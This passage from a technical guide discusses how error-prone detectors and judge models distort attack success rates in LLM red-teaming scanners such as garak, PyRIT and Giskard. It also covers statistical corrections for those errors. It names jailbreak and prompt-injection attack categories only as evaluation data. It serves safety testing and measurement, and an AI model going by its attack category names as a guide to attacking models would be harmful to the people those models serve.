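The check takes little extra work because the model under test doesn't have to answer again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes an Inspect command that applies a new scorer to a saved log and, by default, keeps the old scores alongside the new ones. garak's full report also stores the attempts, so a team can run another detector on them if it also supplies any other data that detector reads.

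Researchers can re-score a whole study this way. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on guardrails, describes replies that GPT-5 nano judged first and GPT-5 mini judged again months later. For one attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, switching judges lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 68% in one test condition and from 32% to 21% in another.

### The disagreement rate

Erez and colleagues define the disagreement rate, D, as the share of replies to which two detectors give different labels:

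D = (1/N) · Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

Here yᵢ is the model's reply to prompt xᵢ, and each term is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the first detector alone flags b replies and the second alone flags c. Then D is (b + c)/N, but the two ASRs differ by (b − c)/N, so they can be equal even when many labels differ.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, scored 1,040 replies to a jailbreak attack with eight detectors, and the first author also labelled every reply. One detector, GPT-4o prompted to rate harm from 1 to 5, flagged 48 replies. The first author also flagged 48, so both attack success rates were 4.6%, but only 32 replies were flagged by both.

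Many garak users already have a second set of scores, because garak often runs several detectors on the same replies. Its FalseAssertion probe tests whether a model rejects false claims. The table below shows ASRs for this probe from AVID's records for Mistral-Small-24B (AVID, 2026), Kimi-K2 and LFM2-24B. Each scan produced 150 replies.

| Model | MustRefuteClaimModel (trained model) | MustContradictNLI (trained model) | MustRefuteClaimKW (keywords) |
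|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18% | 63% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 54% | 55% |
| LFM2-24B | 35% | 78% | 49% |

According to garak's reference page, MustContradictNLI records a hit whenever a reply fails to contradict the claim, so it would flag an evasive answer. On Mistral-Small-24B, it flagged 95 of the 150 replies and MustRefuteClaimModel flagged 27, so the two must disagree on at least 68 replies, or 45%. The keyword detector flagged 28, so it could disagree with MustRefuteClaimModel on as few as 1 reply or as many as 55. To find the actual number, the team has to compare the labels reply by reply.

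If two detectors apply the same criterion and disagree about a reply, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a fraction D of the replies, their error rates therefore add up to at least D, and the worse detector is wrong on at least D/2 of the replies. The error rates can be higher, because both detectors may make the same mistake.

A low disagreement rate means little when hits are rare. If two detectors each report an ASR of 2%, D can't exceed 4%, even if they have no hits in common. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

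κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's moderation classifier, another of the eight detectors that Wan and colleagues tested, agreed with the annotator on 92% of replies. But nearly all of those were replies that both had passed, and κ was only 0.21. Both flagged just 13 of the 93 replies that at least one of them flagged.

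### garak's default detectors against a language model

Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu Research did the largest re-scoring of garak's output, testing version 0.13.2 in March 2026. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times. They count about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs, but their appendix gives at most 1,800 per scan, or 16,200 over nine scans. There are probably far fewer distinct replies, because they set the models' temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical.

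garak's default detectors, most of them rules, labelled each reply. Grok-4.1 then labelled the same replies with one general rubric for all categories. For categories with a disagreement rate above 5%, a third model, GPT-5.2, provided reference labels. It received the goal of the attack, the prompt and the reply, but not the other detectors' labels.

The two detectors disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than 50% in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for Continuation to 97% for Misleading, the category that includes FalseAssertion. The count of 22 may be slightly too high because it seems to include Snowball, where both detectors matched the reference on at least 99% of replies and so can't have disagreed on more than about 2%.

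The default detectors agreed with the reference on 72% of replies, averaged across the 22 categories, and Grok-4.1 agreed on 89%. Two other judges, GPT-4o and Phi-4, reached 85% and 82%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular model. A majority vote of the three judges reached 88%, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone. The table shows agreement with the reference for some of the categories.

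| Category | garak's defaults | Grok-4.1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% | 79.3% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% | 94.0% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
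| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0% | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% | 88.1% |

The first three rows account for about 60% of Grok-4.1's overall advantage. In the other 19 categories, the average gap is 81% to 88%.

Random mistakes can't explain the 2% agreement for Misleading, because a coin toss would match the reference about half the time. The default detector may have passed nearly every reply that the reference flagged, or flagged nearly every reply that the reference passed, or the two sets of labels may be coded in opposite directions. Simple keyword matching may not be the cause, since garak's current documentation lists MustRefuteClaimModel, a trained model, as the main detector for FalseAssertion. The 97% disagreement also doesn't show how much the ASR would change. If the labels were exactly reversed, an ASR of 20% would become 80%, but an ASR of 50% would stay the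 same.

The cause is easier to guess for MalwareGen, whose probes ask for malicious code. garak lists AnyCode as the main detector for one of them. AnyCode searches for code of any kind, using patterns that garak's page on it describes as "tuned for recall rather than precision". It would therefore record a hit if a model declined to write malware and offered a harmless script instead. That suggests false positives, but Erez and colleagues don't divide the default detectors' errors into false positives and misses in this or any other category. Their study shows that garak's defaults often mislabel replies, but not whether the defaults overstate or understate the ASR overall.

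### Where the default detectors did better

The defaults matched the reference more often than Grok-4.1 did in four categories, but two of these differences are tiny. The gap for ANSI Escape is 0.3 percentage points. The percentages for AV Spam Scanning would fit a set of 45 replies, in which case the gap is one reply. In TAP, Grok-4.1 did worse than the defaults, but Phi-4 did better, with 94%.

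Leak Replay is the clearest case for keeping a rule. The defaults reached 88%, Grok-4.1 79%, GPT-4o 61% and Phi-4 57%. These attacks test whether a model repeats text from its training data. A rule can compare the reply with the stored original, while a judge that sees only the prompt and the reply has to recognise the text from memory. The reference model also had to rely on memory, so even the 88% is uncertain.

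Erez and colleagues also replaced the defaults with Grok-4.1 one category at a time, starting with the category that gained the most. The first few replacements raised average agreement from 72% to 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing all the defaults brought it down to 89.3% and added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Almost half of the judge's input came from Latent Injection, a category with long prompts where Grok-4.1 improved agreement by only 2 points.

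A team could therefore get most of the benefit by replacing a few detectors. The exact peak is less certain, because Erez and colleagues used the same labels to choose the order of replacement and to measure the result. A team would have to repeat the comparison on new replies to know whether the seventeenth replacement helps.

### How reliable the reference is

The "accuracy" in this study is agreement with GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. To check GPT-5.2's labels, the first author labelled 200 replies from across the 25 categories. GPT-5.2 agreed on 186 of them, or 93% (95% interval about 89% to 96%). It flagged 10 replies that the author had passed and passed 4 that the author had flagged. Only one person labelled the replies, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

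The reference is probably accurate enough for the overall result. The 17-point gap between Grok-4.1 and the defaults would disappear only if the reference were wrong on at least 8.5% of replies, and Grok-4.1 made all of the same mistakes while the defaults made none of them.

Language models do share mistakes, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges with human labels. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of replies overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The human labels covered only replies that a fifth judge had flagged, so they leave out most plain refusals, on which agreement is probably more trustworthy. But Grok-4.1's 89% agreement may still be partly due to errors it shares with GPT-5.2.

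The check is much weaker for single categories, which had eight labelled replies each on average, and the reference's mistakes were concentrated in a few of them. Four of its 10 false positives were in Encoding and three in ANSI Escape, where it tended to count partial decoding as success. garak's DecodeMatch now requires an exact decoding, so a default detector that correctly applied garak's criterion could be marked wrong here. Three of the reference's four misses were in Topic, where no detector agreed with it on more than 63% of replies.

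Erez and colleagues suggest that when both detectors do badly against the reference, the attack's criterion may be ambiguous and the attack may need to be rewritten or removed. That seems right for Topic, an attack meant to draw the model into controversial subjects, since people could reasonably disagree about what counts as engaging with one.

### What the published ranges mean

Erez and colleagues state in the abstract that scores can vary by up to ±33% depending on the detector. They drew such ranges by adding and subtracting r from Grok-4.1's ASR in each category, where r is one minus the agreement with the reference. In Encoding, for example, agreement was 73.7%, so the range extends 26.3 points in each direction. By the same formula, the range for Topic would be ±40.5 points, wider than the abstract's maximum.

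These ranges show the most an ASR could change if one model's labels were swapped for another's. If Grok-4.1 and the reference disagree on a share r of the replies, their ASRs can differ by at most r, and they differ by that much only if every disagreement goes the same way. The ranges are not confidence intervals, despite their label in the appendix, because they don't depend on the number of replies and have no probability attached. Intervals for the true failure rate require measured recall and false-positive rates.

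Erez and colleagues also note that the ranges have the same width for all three target models and conclude that other scans with the same detector could reuse them. But the widths would match automatically if the formula applied one agreement rate per category to all three models, as its definition suggests. A detector can make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, so a team should measure disagreement again for each new model.

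### Four scanners in 2024

An earlier Fujitsu study, with some of the same researchers, used human labels instead of a reference model. In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. They labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and used them to calculate a margin of error for each reported ASR. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four models.

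| Scanner and attack type | Prompts | Reported ASR | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
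| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

The largest margin, 26.4%, is for garak's context and continuation attacks on Command R, where the detector error rate was 37%. That margin is larger than the reported ASR of 23%. The margin also exceeds the reported ASR for CyberSecEval's code-generation attacks on all four models.

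Brokman and colleagues conclude that PyRIT and Giskard, which rely mostly on language models as judges, have the most reliable detectors, with PyRIT the best. PyRIT's lead is doubtful because it depends on several reported error rates of 0.2% or less, which are hard to explain with so few labelled replies. For garak's gradient-based attacks, for example, there were 60, so a single mistake would give an error rate of 1.7%. The reported values may be fractions printed as percentages, in which case 0.2% should read 20% and Giskard would be slightly ahead of PyRIT on a simple average.

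The labelled set also leaves out ambiguous replies. This makes the human labels more reliable, but it removes the hardest replies, so the detectors' real error rates were probably higher than measured.

The 2024 labels for garak's context and continuation attacks came from 90 prompts in two categories, including Misleading. If the default detector was already wrong on 98% of the Misleading replies, that category can have supplied little more than a third of the labels, or the error rate would have exceeded 37%. The detector may also have changed between versions 0.9 and 0.13.2, or GPT-5.2 may have applied a different criterion from the human labellers. The 2024 figures are too old to describe today's scanners, but they show that the problem isn't specific to garak and persists with judge models.

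### Reading the replies that split the detectors

When two detectors label a reply differently, someone has to read it to determine which label is right. Wan and colleagues found three causes of disagreement in their data, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes the detectors have different criteria. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while two other detectors treated it as parody. To settle such a case, a team has to decide what counts as a failure. The judges in *0%, 45%, or 99%* disagreed in a similar way about replies that gave the runnable structure of an attack without the harmful part.

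Other disagreements are plain errors, which are a reason to change the detector. OpenAI's classifier flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies that the annotator had passed, and a phrase list identified 32 of those as refusals. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The classifier is given the reply without the request, and the subject probably triggered the flags.

The remaining differences come from the cutoff. With the judge that rates harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The ASR from another judge, which scores from 0 to 10, barely changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were near the ends of the scale. Several cutoffs can be tried on saved scores without running the judge again.

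Differences in criteria can produce very low agreement. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on one data set and found a κ of about 0.23 across all seven. Agreement was only κ = 0.03 between StrongReject, which scores how far a reply complies with the request, and a judge built on Claude, but κ = 0.67 between two other language-model judges. When the researchers kept only the replies with high-confidence labels, κ rose to 0.81. That increase is weak evidence about the judges, because the filter favours replies on which they already agree.

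Splits are also a good guide to which replies people should label first. The eight detectors that Wan and colleagues compared agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, passing 918 and flagging 10. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 failures that the annotator found. One detector missed only three failures, so the 918 unanimous passes contain at most three. A team that read only the remaining 122 replies would therefore have found at least 45 of the 48.

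Two detectors would probably miss more failures than eight would. A team that uses this shortcut still needs to label a random sample of the replies that both detectors pass to estimate how many failures they missed.

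## Correcting the reported rate for detector errors

A team that has measured its detector's recall and false-positive rate can use them to estimate the true failure rate. The error formula gives the reported rate that a known true rate would produce, so the team has to solve it for the true rate:

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

Subtracting the FPR from both sides and dividing by TPR − FPR gives:

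α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The tuned detector from the earlier examples has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%. It reports 4.95% for model A, which corrects to (0.0495 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 5%, and 32.6% for model B, which corrects to 40%. Both corrected rates match the true rates. The lenient and strict settings report very different rates, but correcting them gives the same two answers. When the error rates are known, false-positive tuning changes the uncertainty of the corrected rate but not its average.

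Subtracting the FPR alone gives 3.95% for model A, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 4.95%. The subtraction removes slightly too much, because only the 95% of replies that are harmless can produce false positives. It also doesn't add back the fifth of failures that the detector missed. For model B, subtracting the FPR gives 31.6%, which is more than 8 percentage points too low.

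### Negative answers and weak detectors

The corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the FPR. Suppose a model never fails and the detector's FPR is 1%. A scan of 1,000 attempts should produce about 10 hits, but it could easily produce 6, and the corrected rate would then be −0.5%. A slightly negative estimate like this is compatible with a true rate of zero or a little above. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. A team that averages over many attack categories should average first and cut off afterwards, because raising negative estimates to zero pushes the average up.

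A corrected failure rate far below zero means the measured error rates don't apply to the scan. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the average reported rate was less than half the false-positive rate measured on the labelled replies, so the formula gives a failure rate of −42%. With 859 labelled replies, chance can't explain a result that far below zero.

The formula also magnifies errors in the reported rate, because it divides by TPR − FPR. An error of 1 point becomes 1.3 points with the tuned detector and 2 points with the strict one, and would become 10 points if TPR − FPR were only 0.1. When the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. The detector then flags failures and harmless replies equally often, so the number of hits contains no information about the failure rate.

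In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. The judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was about 0.09, with an interval that included zero. The corrected estimates of Gemma's accuracy had intervals covering most of the range from 0% to 100%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

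The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the scan and from both measured error rates. Lee and colleagues combine the three in one formula, written here in scanner terms:

Var(α) = [ASR·(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)²·FPR·(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α²·TPR·(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of attempts in the scan, m₀ is the number of labelled harmless replies and m₁ is the number of labelled failures. The formula assumes that the labelled replies are separate from the scan. The table shows the calculation for the tuned detector on model A, with 1,000 attempts and 200 labelled replies of each kind.

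| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 0.0495 × 0.9505 / 1,000 | 0.0000470 | 50% |
| FPR | 0.95² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 200 | 0.0000447 | 48% |
| Recall | 0.05² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 200 | 0.0000020 | 2% |

The values add up to 0.0000937. Dividing by 0.79² gives a variance of 0.00015. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval is 5% plus or minus 2.4 points.

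Uncertainty about the FPR matters so much because 95% of model A's replies are harmless. The 200 labelled harmless replies should contain only about two false positives. If they contained none, the team would estimate an FPR of zero and a failure rate of 6.2%. If they contained four, the team would estimate an FPR of 2% and a failure rate of 3.8%. Uncertainty about recall hardly matters because so few of model A's replies are failures.

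With the same 400 labels, scanning more attempts cannot narrow the interval below plus or minus 1.7 points.

With so few false positives, the simple interval is also somewhat too narrow. Lee and colleagues adjust it by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels, and about two hits and two passes to the scan. For model A, this changes the interval from 2.6–7.4% to 1.9–7.3%. When they simulated a judge with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 30%, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except when the true rate was near the value at which the judge's errors cancel.

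Model A is close to such a cancellation point. Its uncorrected rate of 4.95% has an interval of only plus or minus 1.3 points, so the correction adds uncertainty and removes almost no error. Fiedler cites a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology showing that corrected estimates can have a larger average squared error than uncorrected ones. That is a weak reason to skip the correction, since a team can't know that its errors cancel without measuring them.

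### Deciding which replies to label

With a fixed budget for labels, an even split between failures and harmless replies is usually wasteful. Lee and colleagues show that, for a fairly accurate detector, the shortest interval comes from a ratio of about:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/ASR − 1) · √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

For the tuned detector on model A, the ratio is 4.3, so about 324 of 400 labels should go to harmless replies and 76 to failures. This narrows the interval from ±2.4 points to ±2.2. The gain is small because half of the variance comes from the scan itself.

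The team doesn't know the error rates in advance, so it starts with a small pilot, for example 10 labels of each kind. It estimates both error rates from the pilot, calculates the ratio and divides the remaining labels accordingly. But ten harmless replies are too few to distinguish an FPR of 1% from one of 8%. If the detector flagged none of them and caught 8 of the 10 failures, the team would assign only 33 labels to failures. The interval would be about 2.3 points either way, still slightly narrower than with an even split.

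A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows whether a reply is a failure until someone has read it. People would have to read about 4,000 of model A's replies, chosen at random, to find 200 failures. Those 4,000 labels would give the failure rate to within 0.7 points without a detector. Choosing the split makes sense mainly when a team already has confirmed failures, perhaps from earlier scans, and can assume that the detector treats them like new ones.

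Labeling 400 randomly chosen replies from model A, without any detector, would give an interval of plus or minus 2.1 points, slightly better than the 2.4 points from the scan and the 400 evenly split labels. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Even assuming unlimited judge labels, they found no judge accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

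### Prediction-powered inference

A team that labels a random sample of the model's own replies can combine its labels with the detector's more efficiently by using prediction-powered inference (PPI). This method, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the detector's average error without separating false positives from misses.

Suppose people label 400 random replies from model A and find 22 failures, or 5.5%. The detector flags 20 of the same replies, or 5.0%, so its rate is half a percentage point too low on this sample. If it flags 4.9% of another 1,000 replies, prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the half point and estimates a failure rate of 5.4%.

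PPI++ refines PPI by adjusting how much weight the detector gets. It starts from the 5.5% that people found and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the detector's rates on the unlabelled and labelled replies. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 leaves the detector out. The team picks the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, so a poor detector gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses these formulas to give the half-width of the 95% interval for model A and the tuned detector, with 400 random replies labelled by people.

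| Method | With 1,000 further replies scored by the detector | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| PPI | 1.9 points | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies being evaluated and the detector is imperfect but better than chance. One reason is that Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to measure the detector's errors, and not to estimate the failure rate directly.

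Ordinary PPI can still give a wider interval than human labels alone if the detector makes many mistakes. With the lenient setting, which wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, the PPI interval for 1,000 further replies is plus or minus 3.6 points. With PPI++, it is plus or minus 1.9 points. False-positive tuning therefore still helps a team that plans to correct its rate, because more accurate detector labels make the interval narrower.

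Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models, using 414 to 494 comparisons per model and treating 10% of them as labelled. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

Rogan–Gladen does worst with weak judges, and these were weak, with TPR − FPR between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide. The judges seem to have added almost nothing, and the main advantage of PPI++ in this test was that it gave their verdicts little weight.

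### When the labelled replies differ from the scanned ones

PPI assumes that the detector's average error is the same on the labelled replies as in the scan. This assumption is wrong if failures are more common in one set than in the other. Suppose the team uses the evenly split set of 200 failures and 200 harmless replies to correct the scan of model A. The tuned detector flags 160 of the failures and 2 of the harmless replies, which is 40.5% of the set, although 50% are failures. PPI would add the 9.5-point difference to model A's reported 4.95% and give 14.5%, almost three times the true rate.

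Rogan–Gladen would still give 5%. It needs only the recall and the FPR to be the same in both sets, so the failure rate can differ. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the test set and between 25% and 75% in the labelled set. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout. If the team knows how it sampled the labelled replies, it can also weight them back to their original proportions before using PPI.

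The correction assumes constant error rates, which requires both the detector's settings and the mix of replies within each class to stay the same. If refusals that quote the attack make up a larger share of the harmless replies in the scan than in the labelled set, the FPR will be higher in the scan.

| Actual error rates in the scan of model A | Reported rate | Corrected with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1% |
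|---|---|---|
| Recall 80%, FPR 1% | 4.95% | 5.0% |
| Recall 80%, FPR 3% | 6.85% | 7.4% |
| Recall 70%, FPR 1% | 4.45% | 4.4% |

For a model that rarely fails, a 2-point error in the false-positive rate throws off the corrected failure rate four times as much as a 10-point error in recall. A team with little time should therefore recheck the false-positive rate first.

Detector error rates differ between attacks and between target models, as earlier examples showed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends reducing the effect of false positives by collecting several flagged replies for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first.

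In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large was much better at judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B than answers from Gemma 3 (TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma). Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero. The uncorrected figures also put Gemma lower, but by only 13 points.

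Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the detector's error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting the reported rate in each group, and then combining the results. This accounts for differences that the team has thought of, but each group needs its own labels.

PPI++ does not avoid the problem when a team has labels only from another model. Fiedler shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if λ equals 1/(TPR − FPR), which makes PPI++ equivalent to Rogan–Gladen. The choice between the methods therefore depends mostly on where the labels come from. PPI++ is better when they come from a random sample of the target model's own replies, while Rogan–Gladen is safer when they come from another model, provided that the detector's error rates are the same for both models.

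### Testing a model against a safety limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit, such as 5%. Comparing the reported rate with that limit can give the wrong answer in either direction. The lenient detector reports about 10% even for a model that never fails, so no model could be expected to pass. With the strict detector, a model that fails in 9% of attempts would have a reported rate of 4.6% and pass.

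Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the rate that the detector would report for a model exactly at the limit:

translated limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·limit

For a 5% limit and the lenient detector, this is 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 14.3%. A model passes only if its reported rate is below the translated limit by a safety margin, which covers chance variation in the scan and in the measured error rates. With L for the limit and L′ for the translated limit, the pass mark is:

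L′ − 1.645·√[L′(1 − L′)/n + L²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − L)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]

With the factor 1.645, a model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The table assumes 1,000 attempts and 200 labels of each kind. Its last column gives the true failure rate at which a model has about an even chance of passing.

| Setting | Translated limit | Pass mark | True rate with an even chance of passing |
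|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 14.3% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Tuned | 5.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Strict | 2.6% | 1.7% | 3.1% |

The test is valid with the lenient detector but nearly useless, because even a model that fails in 1% of attempts would usually not pass. The strict detector misses half of all failures, but it does about as well as the tuned one because the translated limit allows for the misses. With 400 random human labels and no detector, the figure in the last column would be 3.2%, slightly better than with any of the three detectors.

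Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the detector is worth using, assuming a very large number of detector labels and a random sample of human ones. The condition is harder to meet for models that rarely fail. With a 5% limit, the lenient and strict settings never meet it for a model below the limit, and the tuned setting meets it only for models that fail in more than about 3.5% of attempts. For safer models, the team would do better to run the test on the human labels alone.

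The main illustration in *Noisy but Valid* uses a limit of 25%, which makes the detector's task much easier. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chat model's replies, the test often beat human labels alone when the judge was good, but PPI usually did better still. Feng and colleagues accept their test's weaker performance because their method shows which of the judge's error rates is causing problems, which helps a team choose a better judge.

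An ideal version of their test, given the judge's exact error rates, beat every practical method. Restricting the error rates to a plausible range, based on earlier experience, can close part of that gap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach. It criticises methods that measure the error rates first and then correct the result, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate instead.

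*Noisy but Valid* claims in its abstract to guarantee a limit on the chance of passing an unsafe model, but its theorem allows an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow. This error could matter for a scanner with a very low FPR. With an FPR of 0.1%, 200 harmless replies would contain no false positives about 82% of the time. The estimated FPR would then be exactly zero, and the formula would include no uncertainty about it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few labels, and suggest exact intervals for such cases.

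### An audit with errors in one direction

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) present a defence for models that take spoken input. It changes the model's internal activations so that the model is more likely to refuse harmful requests. They measured its effect with a judge model, a version of Mistral 7B trained on human safety labels.

They then checked the judge against human labels for 500 replies. The replies came from five models, with and without the defence, and the annotators didn't know which was which or what the judge had decided.

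| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge's false-positive rate was 13.7% (43 of 314), and its recall was 98.4% (183 of 186). It labelled 45.2% of the sample as unsafe, compared with 37.2% for the annotators. In all 43 false positives, the model refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative.

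Lin and colleagues conclude that their reported attack success rates are upper bounds, and that the benefit of the defence is "if anything, *under-estimated*". The second conclusion follows if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence, because the measured drop is then the true drop multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85. On one test, the defence lowered the measured ASR of Qwen2-Audio from 51.6% to 10.8%. Under that assumption, the true drop would be about 48 points, compared with the measured 40.8.

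But the audit's FPR can't apply to the whole study. In another test, with 520 harmful requests, Qwen2-Audio with the defence had an ASR of 0.58%, which means the judge flagged three replies. At an FPR of 13.7%, it would have flagged about 71 even if the model had never failed, so its FPR on those replies must have been below 1%. The audit sample may also overstate the FPR, because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of most full test sets, and flagged replies were therefore probably overrepresented.

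The defence could plausibly change the FPR in either direction, because it changes how models refuse. If it leads to more refusals followed by explanations, the FPR rises and the measured benefit is too small, as Lin and colleagues say. If it leads to more short, plain refusals, the FPR falls, and part of the measured drop comes from the judge making fewer false positives. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 20% both before and after the defence, while the FPR falls from 13.7% to 3%. With a recall of 98%, the reported rate would still fall from 30.6% to 22.0%.

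This would change the size of the benefit for Qwen2-Audio but would not eliminate it. Even if the FPR fell from 13.7% to zero, the true rate would still have dropped 34 points, from about 45% to 11%. The smaller improvements are less certain. Voxtral-Mini's ASR fell only from 34% to 30%, and a drop of about 5 points in the FPR could account for the whole decrease.

The published table combines the error rates for replies with and without the defence. The audit included replies from both conditions, so Lin and colleagues could test their inference by calculating the rates separately.

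## Comparing models, attacks and scanner versions

Most people who read an attack success rate (ASR) want to compare it with another one, to choose between models, rank attacks or see whether a new release is safer. A detector that makes mistakes can still support such a comparison if its mistakes shift both rates by the same amount. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the shift in each rate as:

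b = FPR·(1 − α) − (1 − TPR)·α

The first term is the share of all replies that are false positives, and the second is the share that are misses. The reported gap between models A and B differs from the true gap by b_B − b_A, so the errors cancel only if b is the same for both models.

Two models with the same true failure rate will have the same reported rate if the detector's recall and false-positive rate (FPR) are also the same for both. If only the true failure rates differ, the reported gap is too small, but the better model still ranks higher. If the detector's error rates differ between the models, the ranking can also be wrong.

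### One detector, two models

In the earlier example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and a detector judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. Yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures determine the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates for each model. The table shows 1,000 replies from each model, labelled C and D.

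| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real failures flagged (of 500) | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies flagged (of 500) | 80 | 150 |
| Reported rate | 46% | 60% |

A larger scan would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 attempts per model, the 14-point gap is already more than six standard errors.

Correcting both rates with one shared set of error rates makes the gap larger. If a team pooled its labelled replies from both models, it would measure a recall (TPR) of 83% and an FPR of 23%. The corrected rates would be 38% for model C and 62% for model D, so the gap would grow from 14 points to 23. This happens because a shared correction divides any mismatch between the models by TPR − FPR, here 0.6. Correcting each model with its own error rates gives 50% for both. A shared correction also widened the gap in Fiedler's biology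 test.

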